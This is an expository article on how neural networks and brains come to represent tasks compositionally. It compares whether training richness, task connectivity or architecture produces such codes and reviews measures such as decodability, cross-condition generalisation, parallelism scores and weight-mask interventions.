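# Compositional task representations in neural networks, and whether rich environments or task structure produce them

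## Compositional task representations, rich environments and task structure

An artificial neural network can learn many tasks at once, and those tasks often share parts. A compositional task representation is a pattern of internal activity in which each part has its own code, and the network represents a whole task by combining these codes. Machine-learning researchers and neuroscientists study such representations because they might explain how a network or an animal performs a task it has never practised. Not every network develops them, and researchers disagree about whether this depends on the variety of the training tasks, the way those tasks overlap, or the network itself.

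Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026), in *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, trained networks on a grid of tasks, each defined by a sensory cue and a motor cue. Every stimulus is an object with a colour, a shape and a size, and each feature takes one of two values (red or blue, for instance), which makes eight possible stimuli. The sensory cue specifies which feature matters on a given trial. The motor cue specifies whether to answer with the index, middle or ring finger, and the answer is either left or right. Three sensory cues crossed with three motor cues give nine tasks, with the sensory cues as rows of the grid and the motor cues as columns. If the sensory cue is colour and the object is red, the correct answer might be "left", and the motor cue determines whether to use the left index, left middle or left ring finger. The rule from red to left is the same in all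 three columns.

Suppose a network trains on eight of the nine cells, and the missing one is "attend to shape, answer with the middle finger". A network with a separate code for each cue has learned from the other two cells in the shape row to turn triangles into "left" and circles into "right". From the other two cells in the middle-finger column, it has learned to send "left" and "right" to the middle fingers. It can combine these operations without changing either, so it can answer correctly on the first trial with the new pair of cues. A network with one code per cell has learned eight separate tables of stimuli and responses, and none of them contains the correct responses for the ninth cell. If it reused the table of a neighbouring cell, it would either use the wrong feature or press with the wrong finger.

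The simplest version of separate codes is additive. Let the activity for a task be a vector **v**, the sum of one vector for the sensory cue and one for the motor cue. Then

**v**(shape, middle) = **v**(shape, index) + **v**(colour, middle) − **v**(colour, index),

because the vectors for "index" and "colour" cancel. All three terms on the right come from trained cells, so training already fixes the vector for the untrained one. A representation with this form is *linearly factored*. Real networks only approximate it, and researchers have several measures of how closely they do.

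A *task factor* is one of the parts that define a task. The grid has two, the feature to attend to and the finger to respond with, and each has three values. In a *compositional* (or separable) representation, each factor has its own code, which stays the same when the other factors change. In a *conjunctive* representation, each combination of factors is coded as a unit. Psychologists also use this distinction. *Cognitive Control* (Badre, 2024), a review of how people use goals to guide their behaviour, contrasts tasks assembled from context-independent constituents with integrated representations that are unique to one task in one context. Typing on a phone is such a constituent if the same mental representations serve for texting, email and web browsing.

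Conjunctive codes, which belong to one task only, are less prone to the interference that shared parts cause. Badre notes, for example, that a person who talks while writing a text message may say aloud a word they meant to type, because both activities draw on the same store of words. Conjunctive codes also protect old tasks from being overwritten when a network learns new ones. Their drawback, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, is that what the network learns in one task does not carry over to others that overlap with it.

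Separate codes do not require separate neurons either. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to judge either the colour or the shape of an object and answer with an eye movement along one of two diagonal axes. The monkeys learned three of the four possible combinations, leaving out shape with the second axis. Single neurons in every recorded region responded to mixtures of task variables. Yet a classifier trained to read the colour category from prefrontal activity in one colour task could also read it in the other, where the eye movements were different. The code for response direction also carried over between the two tasks that shared an axis. In the other regions the colour codes were mostly specific to a task, so one brain can hold shared and task-specific representations at once.

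*Compositional generalisation* is correct performance on new combinations of familiar factor values, such as the ninth cell above. It is a form of out-of-distribution generalisation, in which the test examples differ systematically from the training examples. In a compositional test, only the combinations are new. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) formalises this as a requirement that each factor, considered separately, take the same values in training and test. In the grid, every row and column in the test must already have occurred in training. A shade between two trained shades tests interpolation, and objects larger than any in training test extrapolation. A network may pass or fail those tests for reasons unrelated to how it combines parts.

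### From whether to when

Doubt that neural networks could have compositional representations goes back to 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked neural networks as models of the mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and called this property systematicity. Someone learning a language from an enormous phrase book could learn either sentence without the other, but real speakers are never like that. They argued that the explanation must be that the two thoughts consist of the same parts.

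Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that someone could build a network with only one of these abilities just as easily as a network with both, since nothing in the architecture rules this out. In a footnote, they consider the proposal that a network might represent the sentence with an atomic feature for "John as agent", which is a conjunctive code in the terms used here. They reply that such a feature is no closer to "John as patient" than it is to "has a handle". The same applies to a unit that stands for "shape with middle finger".

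Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, reconstruct the challenge as a dilemma. Either networks fail at compositional behaviour, or they succeed merely by implementing a classical symbol system and so explain nothing new about the mind. Paul Smolensky answered by constructing networks whose vectors do have parts, with one vector for an element and another for its position. David Chalmers pointed out that the argument would also rule out networks that implement symbol systems, which everyone agreed were possible. Robert Hadley observed that a programmer can also build a classical symbol system with gaps in its abilities. Hadley's point seems the most damaging, because if a symbol system can be unsystematic, having parts does not guarantee systematicity, and something else has to explain why a system uses its parts consistently.

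Russin and colleagues illustrate a much older, underlying problem with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans. It has ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred possible sentences. A speaker might know the meanings of the twenty words and a rule for joining them, or might have a separate axiom for each sentence. Both kinds of speaker would behave identically on those hundred sentences. To tell them apart, Evans proposed either looking inside the speaker for structure or introducing a new word in one sentence and testing whether the speaker understands it in others. Current research on neural networks uses both methods.

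At first, the behavioural results supported the critics. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Russin and colleagues report that the networks were nearly perfect when commands were split randomly between training and test. But when the training commands included the verb "jump" only on its own, the recurrent networks in the study were only about 1.2% accurate on commands that combined "jump" with other words.

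Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, argued that researchers should ask "under what conditions" networks generalise, rather than treat generalisation as a yes-or-no matter. Their agent moved about a simulated room and followed written instructions. After learning to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them, it lifted the others on request with near-perfect accuracy. It did much worse on instructions of the form "find something that is not a box". When it had practised negation with 6 words, it was right on 40% of trials with words it had never seen negated, which is below chance. The same architecture reached 60% after practice with 40 words and 78% with 100. More words also meant a larger training set, which Hill and colleagues grant helps networks in general, so the result does not isolate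 variety as the cause, but it does show that a single failure is little evidence of what an architecture can do.

By 2026 there was also good evidence that ordinary networks acquire structured codes without being designed to. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced the internal encodings of several kinds of network, including seven large language models, with vectors built from elements and their positions by an explicit formula. The networks' behaviour stayed largely the same. There is therefore little doubt now that networks can have compositional representations, but researchers still disagree about what makes them likely.

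### Richness, coverage and connectivity

A rich training environment is one obvious candidate, but "rich" has two meanings. It can refer to the number of values each factor takes, which is roughly what Hill and colleagues varied when they went from 6 words to 100, or to the share of possible combinations on which the network trains. Zhang and colleagues use both. They define richness in their introduction as the number of components available for constructing tasks, but in their methods as the proportion of the grid used in the first round of training (33% or 66% of a three-by-three grid, and 25%, 50% or 75% of a four-by-four one). Their poor and rich three-by-three environments contain the same six cues, so they differ only in the share of combinations trained.

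The two quantities can move in opposite directions, so which environment is richer depends on which quantity is meant. Training on all four cells of a two-by-two grid covers 100% of the combinations but only two values per factor. Training on ten cells of a ten-by-ten grid, one in each row and column, covers ten values per factor but only 10% of the combinations.

*Coverage* is a weaker condition, which requires every factor value needed at test to appear in at least one training task. In the three-by-three grid, three tasks can achieve it, for example the diagonal (colour with index, shape with middle, size with ring). If the size and ring task is removed, the network never learns what to do with the size cue, so a test on size would not test recombination.

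The diagonal has another weakness, though, because its three tasks always pair the colour cue with the index cue, and the other cues are paired in the same way. The training data therefore don't determine which cue in each pair selects the feature and which selects the finger. The network could ignore the motor cues and still make no errors.

*Connectivity* describes how far shared factor values link the training tasks. Zhang and colleagues draw each cue as a point and each training task as a line between two points. The set is connected if one can travel along the lines from any cue to any other. The diagonal gives three separate lines, so it has coverage without being connected. Two training sets of five tasks show that connectivity can also differ when everything else is equal:

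- Colour with index and middle, shape with middle and ring, size with ring. The lines form a single chain through all six cues.
- Colour with index and middle, shape with index and middle, size with ring. The first four tasks form a block, and the fifth stands alone.

Both sets cover every cue and contain five of the nine combinations. In the second set, however, each of the four untrained combinations pairs a cue from the block with a cue from the isolated task, and the network was not trained on any task that pairs cues in this way.

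*Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which such a gap can prevent generalization. Its tasks combine modules, which are sets of network weights that a "teacher" network adds together and a "student" network has to recover from examples. With six modules, the student trains on the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6. It has seen every module and may fit every training task perfectly, yet it may still fail on a task that combines modules 1 and 6. The student may have arranged its internal neurons in one order for modules 1 to 3 and in another for modules 4 to 6, and no training task exposes the mismatch. Adding the pair 3–4 to the training tasks fixes the problem.

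Richness and connectivity are easy to confuse because they rise together in small grids. Connecting the six cues of a three-by-three grid takes at least five tasks, so three tasks cannot do it, while six tasks that cover all the cues always do. Comparing three training tasks with six therefore changes both the share of combinations and the connectivity.

In learning theory, "rich" also describes how training changes a network, in contrast to "lazy". In lazy learning, the internal representations barely change and training mostly adjusts the final readout. In rich learning, also called *feature learning*, training reshapes the representations themselves. According to *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025), large initial weights or very wide layers push a network towards lazy learning, while small initial weights or narrow layers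 push it towards feature learning. Either kind of learning can occur in a rich or a poor environment.

### The two questions

What, then, produces compositional representations? There are three candidate answers.

- Richer training does, as Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, conclude from simple networks that developed separable codes when they had to learn many tasks.
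- The arrangement of the training tasks does, since in the analysis of Schug and colleagues a student that fits its training tasks perfectly is sure to recover the underlying modules only if those tasks cover and connect them.
- The network and its way of learning do, a view that Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, support with the finding that compositional structure appears only at certain depths and with certain sparse patterns of connections between units.

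These answers are compatible in principle, and the dispute is largely about which factor contributes most. Zhang and colleagues compare richness and connectivity directly and attribute the separable cue codes to richness.

The other question is whether compositional representations explain a network's success on new combinations. The grid example works only if the rest of the network uses the shape code in the same way with every finger cue. Wiedemer and colleagues trained a network to draw pictures of two simple figures, giving it the true position, shape, size and colour of each figure as separate inputs. It drew the training pictures almost perfectly but failed on new pairings of figures it had already drawn. Although its inputs were already separated, the network had learned to use them only in the combinations it saw in training.

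## How researchers test whether a representation is compositional

Separate codes and success on new combinations do not always occur together, as in the drawing network of Wiedemer and colleagues, so researchers test for them separately. A behavioural test measures accuracy on combinations left out of training. A representational test measures how a network's internal activity is arranged, regardless of the answer it gives.

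### Accuracy on held-out combinations

Zhang and colleagues train a network on some cells of the task grid, freeze its weights, and then present the untrained cells without feedback. If the network kept learning, it could learn a new cell from scratch, and its accuracy would no longer show how much it had carried over from the trained cells.

A single accuracy figure can hide different kinds of mistakes. The three-by-three grid has six possible responses, so guessing gives about 17%. On an untrained cell, a network that uses the correct finger but attends to the wrong feature scores 50%, because the two features call for the same answer on four of the eight stimuli. A network that attends to the correct feature but uses the wrong finger scores 0%. Only a breakdown of the errors would show that each network has carried over one of the two cues.

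Correct answers on new tasks are also ambiguous, because the network may have combined two separate codes, or the new task may be close enough to a trained one for the old responses to work. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) tested whether this kind of similarity affects people's accuracy by comparing new tasks that shared different numbers of rules with a practised one. Each task combined one of four logical rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules, giving 64 possible tasks. Participants practised four tasks that together used all twelve rules equally often. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Participants scored 87.7% on the practised tasks, 84.9% on new tasks that shared two rules with a practised one, and 83.5% on new tasks that shared only one.

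Ito and colleagues take this gradient as a sign that people transfer rules between tasks. It also suggests that a little of the learning stayed tied to particular combinations of rules, since all the new tasks should have been about equally easy if the twelve rules had fully independent codes.

A network may fail because its internal code is conjunctive, or because its later layers badly combine codes that are separate. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases, so researchers have to examine the network's internal activity.

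### Measuring the arrangement of activity

Take a network with three units and four tasks, which cross two features with two fingers. The activity for each task is a vector of three numbers:

- **a** = (0, 0, 0) for colour with the index finger
- **b** = (1, 0, 0) for shape with the index finger
- **c** = (0, 1, 0) for colour with the middle finger
- **d** = either (1, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1) for shape with the middle finger

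If **d** is (1, 1, 0), the four points form a square. If **d** is (0, 1, 1), one corner is out of place and the arrangement is twisted. In both arrangements, switching from colour to shape moves the activity by a distance of exactly 1, whichever finger is in use, so researchers can distinguish the arrangements by the direction of the change but not by its size. In the square, the switch always raises the first unit's activity. In the twisted arrangement, it raises the first unit's activity with the index finger but the third unit's with the middle finger, so the code for "shape" depends on the finger.

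*Linear decodability* is the accuracy with which a linear readout recovers a factor from the activity. The readout multiplies the activity **r** by a set of weights **w**, adds a constant k, and answers

"shape" if **w** · **r** + k > 0, and "colour" otherwise.

Researchers fit **w** and k to part of the data and score the readout on the rest. Both arrangements allow a perfect readout, based on whether the first unit exceeds 0.5 in the square and whether the sum of the first and third units exceeds 0.5 in the twisted arrangement. A score of 100% therefore means that the activity carries the factor in an easily readable form, but the code may still differ between contexts. This is especially hard to rule out when the readout is trained on every combination, as in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), which trains its readouts on a balanced set that merges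 the training and test combinations.

High decodability is particularly weak evidence in the twisted arrangement, because a linear readout can recover any division of the four tasks into two pairs. This includes the rather meaningless division that pairs **a** with **d** and **b** with **c**, which no linear readout can recover in the square. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call the average accuracy over all such even divisions *shattering dimensionality*. When it is at its maximum, a linear readout will succeed for any factor that divides the tasks evenly.

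Bernardi and colleagues use a stricter test for separate codes, *cross-condition generalisation*. It holds back whole tasks, rather than some trials of every task as ordinary decoding does. The score is the readout's accuracy on the held-back tasks, averaged over the possible ways of choosing them. A readout fitted only to **a** and **b** classifies tasks by whether the first unit exceeds 0.5. In the square, it classifies **c** and **d** correctly. In the twisted arrangement, it gets **c** right but misclassifies **d** as a colour task, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

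Researchers applied the cross-condition test and measured shattering dimensionality in neurons from the hippocampus and two prefrontal regions of monkeys. The monkeys switched without warning between two contexts, in which the same four images called for different responses. This gave eight types of trial, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. In all three regions, several variables, including the context, passed the cross-condition test, and shattering dimensionality was also high. A moderately distorted square can have both properties, so a brain or network can have largely separate codes and still draw many other distinctions.

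A score below chance can be evidence of a shared code. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* trained a readout to tell whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right. The readout scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the person had chosen, but 0.32 for the prey they had not chosen. With no shared code, the score would be about 0.5. The lower score means that the readout's axis also carried the position of the unchosen prey, but with left and right reversed.

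Cross-condition generalisation can also be a lenient test. In the twisted arrangement, a readout for the finger trained on **a** and **c** is perfect on **b** and **d**, even though switching fingers moves the activity in directions about 55 degrees apart. Johnston and Fusi add a harder test for continuous factors, in which they fit a linear regression on half of the space of factor values and test it on the other half. A classifier is correct whenever a point falls on the right side of a boundary, but a regression has to predict the value itself, so even small distortions lower its score. They compare this score with ordinary cross-validated performance over the whole space, a ceiling that a perfectly separable code would reach.

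The *parallelism score* compares the directions themselves. For each setting i of the other factors, subtract the activity for colour from the activity for shape, which gives a difference vector **v**ᵢ. Then

PS = the average of cos(**v**ᵢ, **v**ⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For the feature factor, the square scores 1 and the twisted arrangement scores 0. Real scores are often much closer to 0 than to 1. Ito and colleagues computed the score from brain scans, using 16 difference vectors for each pair of rules. In the regions where the score was statistically significant, meaning only that randomly shuffled labels rarely scored as high, it was 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules. Noise in the scans lowers these scores, so they do not measure how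 parallel the underlying codes are.

Another measure is the *fit to a linearly factored representation*, the share of the variation in activity that sums of one vector **u** per factor value reproduce:

R² = 1 − Σ‖**r** − (**u**_feature + **u**_finger)‖² / Σ‖**r** − **r̄**‖²,

where **r̄** is the mean activity and both sums run over all the data. At R² = 1, the sums reproduce every vector exactly, as they do for the square. The twisted arrangement scores 0.8, which sounds close. But if **d** were the untrained task, the additive rule would predict **b** + **c** − **a** = (1, 1, 0), and the true vector (0, 1, 1) differs from this in two of its three units.

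This measure is inflated on small grids, because the fit has almost as many free vectors as there are tasks. Independent random vectors on an n-by-n grid have an average R² of 2/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for a two-by-two grid, 0.5 for a three-by-three grid and 0.18 for a ten-by-ten grid. An R² of 0.5 would therefore be unremarkable in Zhang and colleagues' smaller grid but substantial in a large one. A code can also be additive even if its factors are not at right angles, so *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* measures the angle between them separately.

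Zhang and colleagues use *cue sensitivity*, which they define for a layer L and two tasks that differ in one cue:

Sens(L; T₁, T₂) = cos(h(T₁, L), h(T₂, L)).

Here h is the layer's mean activity across stimuli, T₁ is a trained task and T₂ an untrained one. A high score means the layer is *insensitive* to the cue, despite the score's name. Zhang and colleagues look for layers with a low score for one cue and a high score for the other. They take this as a sign that the network has separated the two cues.

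In the example, the cosine between **c** and **d** is 0.71 in both arrangements. It is undefined for **a**, which has no direction. The measure shows how strongly a layer responds to a change of cue, but not whether the response is the same in every context, so it cannot establish on its own that a code is compositional.

Zhang and colleagues' networks use sigmoid units, whose activity is always between 0 and 1, so the cosine cannot fall below zero, and any baseline activity that the tasks share pushes it towards 1. The parallelism score and R² subtract this baseline. Averaging over stimuli also hides some changes between tasks. For example, a unit that represents the answer "left" is active for half the stimuli whether the cue is colour or shape, so its mean stays the same even though its response to a red circle may reverse.

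### How representational measures can mislead

A measure may describe a network's activity correctly and still be a poor guide to what the network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature is the value of one digit, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other digits is odd or even. Each feature has its own output, and both matter equally to the task. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new strings.

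The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained, using the R² of a regression that predicts the activity from the feature, the reverse of decoding. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one, so someone who relied on that plot would conclude that the network computed a single feature.

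Easy features explained more variance than hard ones partly because the networks learned them first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest came from complexity, because a network can work out whether a sum is odd through several intermediate steps, which spread the variance over several patterns of activity. Once the researchers counted all the patterns of the four relevant digits and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. But the easy feature does not always dominate, and in one experiment with images, networks with connections that skip layers represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

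These biases can distort a test for compositional codes. If the finger code in the twisted arrangement becomes ten times stronger, so that **c** is (0, 10, 0) and **d** is (0, 10, 1), R² rises from 0.8 to more than 0.99. But the feature code is as twisted as before, and a readout fitted to **a** and **b** still fails on **d**. One strong factor can therefore make a code look almost perfectly additive while a weaker factor remains conjunctive.

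*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports R² scores for activity that has been whitened, meaning rescaled to have the same variance in every direction. In the example, whitening lowers R² to 0.67, the average for random vectors on a grid of this size, however strong the finger code is. Researchers compute the parallelism score and cross-condition generalisation for one factor at a time, which also avoids the problem.

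Comparisons between networks have similar weaknesses. In *representational similarity analysis*, researchers measure how much a network's activity differs between each pair of inputs, then correlate these differences with another network's. Lampinen and colleagues found that two networks trained on hard features could be less similar to each other by this measure than to a network that computed only easy ones. A close match with a network known to be compositional is therefore weak evidence that another network is compositional.

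The choice of measure matters even more in recurrent networks, whose activity unfolds over time. In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) started from earlier evidence that such networks solve a compound task by combining the dynamics of its subtasks. In one such task, the network has to hold its decision through a delay and then choose the weaker of two inputs instead of the stronger. They used networks trained freely on the compound task as the reference, and compared them with networks that had first practised all of the subtasks, networks that had first practised only some, and untrained networks. If the earlier account is right, networks that practised all of the subtasks should resemble the reference most and untrained networks least.

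Guilhot and colleagues tried three measures, with 72 networks in each group. Two were static measures, Procrustes analysis and centred kernel alignment, which compare the shapes that the activity traces out and ignore how it moves along them. The third, *dynamical similarity analysis*, fits a linear rule that predicts each moment's activity from earlier activity, then compares the rules between networks. Only the dynamical measure put the groups in the expected order. It was also the only one on which networks with more dissimilar activity differed more in accuracy, as they should if the measure reflects what the networks compute.

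That last relationship was weak, with dissimilarity accounting for only 12% of the variance in the accuracy gaps. The dynamical measure also did not detect gradual differences between networks that had practised more or fewer of the same subtasks. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a static measure can miss shared structure in a recurrent network. It is less direct evidence of composition, because resemblance to a reference network does not show that a network has a separate code for "delay" or for "choose the weaker".

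A readout may also fail to recover a factor that the network does use. Lampinen and colleagues give an extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which is a method of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The computation depends on the underlying values, but without the key the encrypted data looks like noise. Trained networks are unlikely to be this opaque, but a failed linear readout rules out only a linear encoding of the factor.

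### From decodable to used

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how different fields think about representation, separates three claims about internal activity: that it carries information, that the information is in a usable format, and that the system uses it. A successful linear readout supports the claim about format, but it cannot show that the system uses the information. A unit whose outgoing weights were all zero could encode the finger cue perfectly and have no effect on any response. Information can also be decodable without any learning, as Lampinen and colleagues found when they decoded their easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

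Parallelism, cross-condition generalisation and R² describe a representation's format more closely than plain decodability does, but like plain decodability, they do not show that the network uses that format. In all of these analyses, the researcher supplies the readout. The network's own readout is in the weights of its later layers, which may draw on something other than the structure the researcher measured.

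To show that a network uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and observe the network's behaviour. For each of two features, one easy and one hard, Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the activity pattern associated with the feature's absence from the pattern associated with its presence. Adding this difference to the network's activity, or subtracting it, reversed the network's answer about that feature on every test item and left its answer about the other feature unchanged. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one. Its representation fully controlled the answer even though it explained only about a twentieth of the variance.

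Researchers could use the same method to test composition directly. They would add **b** − **a**, the change from colour to shape measured with the index finger, to the middle-finger activity **c**, and check whether the network then performed the shape task with the middle finger. In the square, the sum is exactly **d**. In the twisted arrangement, it is (1, 1, 0), which matches none of the four tasks. Success would be evidence that the code is the same across fingers and that the later layers use it.

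Baker and colleagues describe another causal test, called stitching, which feeds one network's activity into the later layers of a second network. If the second network still performs well, its later layers can use the first network's representation, something similarity scores alone don't show.

Researchers can also intervene on the weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. They trained the mask to preserve performance on one subtask, with a penalty on kept weights so that it would delete those the subtask does not need. Inverting the mask deletes the needed weights and keeps the rest. If the network can still perform another subtask, that subtask does not depend on the deleted weights.

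Csordás and colleagues tested whether a network would reuse the same adder for two pairs of numbers, each with its own input and output units. They found that it used a separate adder for each pair. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, keeping only the weights identified for the first pair gave 100% accuracy on that pair and 1%, which is chance level, on the second. Deleting those weights cut accuracy on the first pair to 2% and left the second at 100%. Deletion in a feedforward network gave a similar but less clean result, with 20% accuracy on the first pair and 94% on the second.

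The network learned addition twice, once for each set of inputs and outputs. But when addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared some weights, mostly in the input and output layers. Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depended more on where information entered and left the network than on whether the operations were similar.

They also applied masks to networks trained on the "walk twice" commands of Lake and Baroni, and found weights that the networks needed only for certain combinations of words, even though the same rules governed the other combinations. Deleting those weights damaged performance on those combinations, which is more direct evidence of a conjunctive solution than a low readout score. The networks were small by later standards, so the method is now more useful than the findings for understanding what networks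 learn.

Weight masks also have limits. Inverting a mask gives a clear answer only if the two functions use entirely different weights. Training a mask might find a subnetwork that the intact network did not use, though the inverted mask offers some protection against this. Separate weights also do not prove that a solution is conjunctive, because, as Csordás and colleagues point out, a compositional network could still have duplicate copies of a part.

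Even a successful intervention does not establish exactly what the activity represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to moving dark spots and controls the capture of prey. Researchers have known this for decades but still disagree about the content and format of the representation. Choosing what to intervene on is also a problem. Lampinen and colleagues note that candidates often come from correlational analyses, which favour strongly represented features, so researchers may never run a causal test on a weak but essential code.

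## The view that richer training produces compositional representations

According to this view, a network that learns only a few tasks can represent them in many ways, and further tasks rule some of these out. A network that sorts fruit only by whether it is ripe can discard everything except that yes-or-no answer. If it must also apply a rule that weighs ripeness against size, it can no longer discard size. With ten such rules, it can either store ten separate answers or store ripeness and size and derive every answer from them. Storing the two quantities takes fewer dimensions of activity, and the difference grows with each further rule. On this view, separate codes for each factor use the fewest dimensions of any representation that supports all the training tasks.

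Johnston and Fusi put a version of this argument in mathematical form. Let **x** hold the values of D factors. Each of P tasks draws a flat boundary through the space of factor values and asks which side **x** is on. The correct answers are then the signs of A**x**, where the matrix A has one row **a**ᵢ per task. If a linear readout W turns the activity **r** into answers, the error on one stimulus is

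L = ½ ‖sign(A**x**) − W**r**‖².

Training reduces this error by making **r** more like a linear transformation of the correct answers, so the activity ends up with about as many dimensions as the answers have. For two tasks whose vectors have length 1, the covariance of the answers is

1 − (2/π) arccos(**a**ᵢ · **a**ⱼ) ≈ (2/π) **a**ᵢ · **a**ⱼ.

The approximation is close when the vectors are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors usually are if there are many factors. Apart from the constant 2/π, the right-hand side is the covariance of A**x** itself, which has at most D dimensions, however many tasks there are. With twenty tasks and five factors, the strongest part of the activity should therefore be a five-dimensional code for the factors.

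The approximation fails for a task paired with itself, where the true value is 1 but the formula gives 0.64. Each task therefore adds some variance that it shares with no other task. The argument predicts a layer in which the factor code dominates but some task-specific variance remains.

### How many tasks it takes

Johnston and Fusi tested the prediction on feedforward networks, using stimuli that vary along five continuous factors. To avoid giving the networks a separate code for each factor, they first passed the five values through another network, which they had trained to scramble them across 500 units, with only about 4% active for any one stimulus. A readout fitted to this activity in one half of the factor space did well there but failed in the other half.

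The networks received the scrambled activity as input and simultaneously performed P tasks, each of which classified the stimulus into one of two categories. Each task used a random boundary, so it usually depended on all five factors. Richness here means the number of tasks, a third measure alongside the number of values per factor and the share of combinations trained. Johnston and Fusi trained ten networks for each value of P and examined the 50 units just before the output.

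With one task, the activity lay along a single line. With two, it lay mostly in a plane, and as the number of tasks passed the number of factors, the codes for the factors became almost completely separate. Once the networks had learned 8 tasks, a classifier fitted in one half of the factor space was more than 90% accurate in the other half. The stricter regression test exceeded an r² of 0.8 with 9 tasks. The regression result is more surprising because the networks represented how large each factor was, even though they had received only yes-or-no feedback.

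The result held up when Johnston and Fusi made the tasks less tidy, though some versions needed more tasks:

| Training tasks | Tasks needed for over 90% classifier accuracy | Tasks needed for regression r² above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random boundaries | 8 | 9 |
| Unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers | 9 | 9 |
| Each task applies in only half of the factor space | 14 | 14 |
| Each example gives the answer to only one task | 11 | 14 |

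They also changed the inputs. Separate codes appeared when each input unit responded to a small region of the factor space, much as neurons in early sensory areas do. Separate codes also appeared for pictures of chairs and simple shapes that were first processed by a network trained to recognise objects, although the regression scores were only moderately high. The exception was inputs built from random, rapidly varying functions of the factors. When these functions varied most rapidly, the classifier still did well in the untrained half of the space, but the regression stayed at chance. Networks that learned from rewards instead of correct answers developed separate codes when trained on around ten tasks, even though they failed to learn some of them.

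One result from Johnston and Fusi suggests that training on many tasks is not enough to produce separate codes for the factors. They created tasks by dividing the factor space into boxes and randomly assigning each box the answer "yes" or "no". Knowing the answers to one such task barely helps predict the answers to another, so P tasks need roughly P dimensions, and coding the five factors does not reduce that number. Networks trained on 15 of these tasks did not develop separate codes. However, networks trained on 15 ordinary tasks along with more than 45 random ones still developed strongly separable codes. More tasks therefore help if enough of them depend on the same factors in a simple way.

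### When the context changes the task

In these experiments, the network answers every question about every stimulus, but in Zhang and colleagues' task grid, a cue determines what the network should do with the stimulus on each trial. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) studies a situation closer to the grid. Its networks had one hidden layer and received three relevant factors, four irrelevant ones and a signal indicating which of two contexts applied. Each task had a different boundary in each context.

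A linear readout usually cannot solve such a task from fully separate codes, because the context has to change how the answer depends on the other factors. The hidden layer must therefore mix context with those factors, which it can do in several ways. For example, objects that are red or blue and triangular or round give eight stimuli across two contexts. One task requires "yes" to red objects in the first context and to blue objects in the second. A network can solve it with different units for the two contexts. It can also use different units for the two colours, since each group then only has to respond to the context, but different units for the two shapes would not help.

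If the network must also learn a task that requires "yes" to triangles in the first context and to circles in the second, then by the same reasoning, different units for the two colours no longer work. Of the three ways to divide the units, only division by context works for both tasks, and it would work for any further task of this kind. Johnston and Fusi calculate that the number of alternative divisions shrinks rapidly as tasks are added.

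This is the clearest form of the ruling-out argument, but the surviving code is not fully compositional, because it is separable within a context and conjunctive across contexts. A group of units for the first context may well code colour and shape separately, but the second context has its own codes for the same two features, so the code for "red" changes with the context.

The outcome also depended on whether the inputs mixed the factors together. When each factor had its own input dimension, the hidden layer split into groups of units, each active in one context and nearly inactive in the other, whether the network learned one task or ten. When the inputs thoroughly mixed the factors, networks trained on one task showed no such organisation, but networks trained on more tasks developed a separate set of directions for each context, spread over shared units.

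Practice on more tasks helped networks learn new tasks in a familiar context but made little difference with stimuli they had never seen. Simpler inputs helped with new stimuli but made little difference to learning new tasks in a familiar context. This is a problem for the view that rich training explains compositional generalisation as well as compositional codes, because new combinations of familiar features are more like new stimuli than like new tasks with old stimuli.

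### A theorem about learning many tasks at once

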